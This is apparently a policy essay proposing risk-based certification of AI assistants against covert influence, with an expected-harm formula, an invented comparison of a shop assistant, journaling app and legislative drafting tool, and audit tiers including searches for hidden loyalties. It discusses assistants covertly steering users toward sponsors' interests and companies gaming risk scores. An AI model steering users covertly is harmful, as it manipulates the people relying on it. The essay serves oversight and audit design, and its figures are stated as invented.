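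A label can also make an influential job sound trivial. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, congressional staff use mostly the same commercial models as the public to research issues, summarise bills and draft memos. This is clerical work, but when a staff member asks for policy options, the model has to list one first. The staff member may rewrite the whole memo and still keep the model's choice of options. Many offices use the same few models, so a small bias could affect all those offices in the same direction.

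The EU's list of high-risk uses can be a poor guide to a tool's consequences. A tool that drafts a judgment in a small claims case is high-risk, but none of the Commission's examples covers a tool that drafts laws for a whole country.

### What job labels get right

Labels are predictable, because a company knows before launch what it will sell. They are easy to enforce, since an inspector can read an advertisement much faster than a million conversations. They also match existing duties. Lawyers and therapists have professional rules about competence and conflicts of interest, and a regulator could apply similar rules to software marketed as doing their work. Bonardi and Branting compare their accuracy threshold to the pass mark in a lawyer's licensing exam.

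Risk scores are easier to manipulate. A company could split one assistant into five smaller products, or base its score on a study too small to detect much influence. It has a reason to do so if a low score lets it avoid a million-dollar audit.

Companies can game labels too, for example by selling a therapy app as a "wellness diary". It is also harder than it seems to predict which products a label will cover. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warns that plaintiffs may argue that any chatbot with human-like features counts as a companion. Still, a label is a good reason to ask for some evidence, because a user who believes they are talking to a therapist may lower their guard.

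### Testing by subject of conversation

Google DeepMind found that manipulation varies by domain and country. The domains, such as finance and health, were subjects of conversation rather than jobs given to the assistant. The result therefore supports testing an assistant on every important subject its users raise, in each country where they live, rather than relying on its job label. For example, a shop's AI assistant needs a test on health if customers ask it about diet pills.

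The weak effects on health also don't justify requiring less proof for medical assistants. They suggest that one model influenced people less on that subject, but they don't measure how much harm a wrong medical decision can do.

A certifier could use the legal proposal's classifier to sort conversations by subject. Any subject that made up more than 1% of conversations would need its own test, as would rarer subjects where a mistake could be severe. The assistant could tell users when a conversation moved to a subject the certificate didn't cover. But conversations change subject gradually, so the classifier would sometimes detect the change too late.

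### A risk profile

A simple way to compare assistants is to estimate how much harm covert influence would do in a year:

H = q × D × s × c.

Here q is the probability that someone steers the assistant in a given year, which depends on who has an interest in doing so. D is the number of decisions the assistant informs, which grows with the number of people it reaches. The variable s is the share of those decisions that an unnoticed slant would change, and c is the average harm from a wrong decision, summed over everyone it affects.

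Three features of an assistant can increase s:

s = s₀ × M × P × K.

The starting value, s₀, applies to a single conversation with an assistant that only gives advice. The multiplier M accounts for memory and emotional dependence, which let influence build up. New York's law on companion chatbots already refers to memory of users and to unprompted messages, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. P accounts for the power to act, because an assistant that places orders itself gives the user less chance to object. K accounts for the number of institutions that rely on the same model, because institutions that share a model are less likely to catch each other's mistakes. Each multiplier is 1 if its feature is absent.

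### Three invented assistants

The table scores a shop assistant, a journaling app and a drafting tool. All the inputs are invented.

| Input | Shop assistant | Journaling app | Drafting tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People using it | 2 million customers | 100,000 users | 3,000 legislative staff |
| Decisions a year (D) | 20 million purchases | 200,000 personal decisions | 1,000 provisions that become law |
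| Chance that someone steers it (q) | 50% | 2% | 5% |
| Decisions changed, before multipliers (s₀) | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Memory and dependence (M) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Power to act (P) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared model (K) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost of a wrong decision (c) | $5 | $2,000 | $50 million |
| Expected harm a year (H) | $5 million | $80,000 | $50 million |

The shop assistant earns a commission and remembers its customers, so its maker has a reason to steer them and the information to do it well. The money at stake may be considerable. Jones Walker's *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?* (2026) cites a disclosure by Macy's that users of its chatbot spent 400% more than other shoppers. People who already plan to buy something may be more likely to use the chatbot, so this doesn't prove that it persuaded them.

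The journaling app's maker markets it as therapy and charges a single fee. The app has no memory and no sponsors, so few people would gain by steering its users. The drafting tool has the fewest users, but a slanted provision, such as a loophole in a tax law, could cost the public a great deal. Offices on opposite sides of a bill use the same model, which makes it harder for either side to spot a slant.

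The therapy app ranks last of the three in the risk profile, with less than a fiftieth of the shop assistant's expected harm. A regulator who ranked the assistants by job title would probably put it first, far ahead of the other two. Jones Walker, for example, says that the potential harm from a shopping assistant "differs wildly" from that of an AI therapist.

The low score applies only to covert influence. A journaling app could still do serious harm by responding badly to a suicidal user, so it needs separate safety checks even if its maker is honest.

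None of the three assistants clearly falls under the high-risk list or either state's companion law:

| Rule | Shop assistant | Journaling app | Drafting tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Annex III | Not listed | Not listed, though it could fall under the product rules if it counts as a medical device | Not among the Commission's examples |
| California | Exempt if it only does customer service | Probably outside, because it can't sustain a relationship | Probably exempt as a productivity tool |
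| Washington | Exempt unless it sustains a relationship and stirs emotions | Probably outside, for the same reason | Outside, because the law covers only personal use |

The EU's ban on manipulation applies to all three, but only where someone can show both a prohibited technique and significant harm.

### How the ranking changes

The least certain input is q, the chance that someone steers the assistant. If q for the drafting tool is 0.5% instead of 5%, its expected harm falls to $5 million, the same as the shop assistant's. The cost of a wrong decision matters just as much. If the shop assistant sold holidays and each wrong decision cost the customer $50, with everything else unchanged, its expected harm would match the drafting tool's original $50 million. If only town councils used the drafting tool and a bad provision cost $100,000, the tool's expected harm would be $100,000.

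The journaling app could also move up quickly, even with the same name and the same 100,000 users. Suppose its maker adds memory and users become attached to the app, so that M rises to 4. Expected harm is then $320,000. If the maker also starts taking referral fees from clinics, and q rises to 50%, expected harm reaches $8 million, more than the shop assistant's.

### How much evidence each assistant needs

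An audit is worth paying for if it prevents more harm than it costs. Let t be the share of hidden steering that an audit catches, and C its cost. If the company stops the steering as soon as the audit finds it, a more thorough audit is worth the extra money when

(t₂ − t₁) × H > C₂ − C₁.

Suppose a basic outside test costs $30,000 and catches 30% of hidden steering, a moderate audit costs $1 million and catches 60%, and a high-level audit costs $5 million and catches 80%. The basic test is worth its cost when the expected harm from hidden steering exceeds $100,000. The moderate audit is worth its extra cost over the next cheaper option above about $3.2 million, and the high-level audit above $20 million. These detection rates are guesses and would have to be replaced with rates measured in trials with planted cases.

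| Tier | Expected harm a year | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration | Under $100,000 | A public list of everyone who pays for or profits from the assistant's answers, and a way for users to report steering |
| Basic | $100,000 to $3.2 million | The declaration, plus matched comparisons by an outside tester for each interest on the list |
| Moderate | $3.2 million to $20 million | An audit at AAL-2, experiments on people for the main subjects, and monitoring after release |
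| High | Over $20 million | An audit at AAL-3 or above, a search for hidden loyalties with measured sensitivity, and attestation that includes the system prompt |

The shop assistant belongs in the moderate tier and the drafting tool in the high tier. Staff edits to the drafts shouldn't lower the tool's tier. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the Commission similarly considers that human involvement doesn't change how the Act classifies high-risk systems.

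A small company can't inspect the weights of a model that it rents, so the model needs a tier of its own. A thousand apps like the journaling app, all running on the same model, would together have an expected harm of $80 million. The model's developer would pay for one high-tier audit of it, and each app's maker would only have to provide evidence about its own prompt, memory and sponsors.

Any change that raises H above a threshold should move the assistant to a higher tier. The company controls some of these changes, such as adding memory, taking on a sponsor or letting the assistant place orders, so it should provide the new evidence before launch. If the shop assistant started reordering goods without asking, and P rose to 5, its expected harm would reach $25 million and it would need a high-level audit before that change launched. A company can't fully control how many people use its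 product or what they ask, so it could have 90 days to respond to growth or a new subject. Adoption by a court, ministry or legislature should trigger a review before staff use the assistant.

The EU's trigger is narrower. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will fall under them only if their design changes significantly. A chatbot that gained ten million users without a design change wouldn't meet that condition. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

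To make the score harder to game, the certifier should take the number of users from server logs and the list of interests from contracts. It should count one company's similar products together, and use the higher end of the range for any input the company can't support. Even a company in the lowest tier should file its reasons for being placed there. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the EU similarly requires makers to register systems they claim are exempt from the high-risk category, though with less information than before.

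Job labels can then set a minimum. Anything sold as a lawyer, therapist, doctor or financial adviser would need at least the basic test, and anything sold to courts or legislatures would need at least a moderate audit. The risk profile could raise these requirements but never lower them. The journaling app would need only a declaration based on its score, but it would need the basic test if sold as "therapy". Its maker could avoid the label by calling the app a diary, but would save only $30,000.

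General assistants have no job label, so their tier would depend entirely on the score. An assistant that receives 3.8 million requests for personal guidance a day would handle about 1.4 billion a year. If one in ten led to a real decision, and the other inputs were the same as the journaling app's, the expected harm would be about $55 million a year. That would put the assistant in the high tier even without counting its conversations about money or politics.
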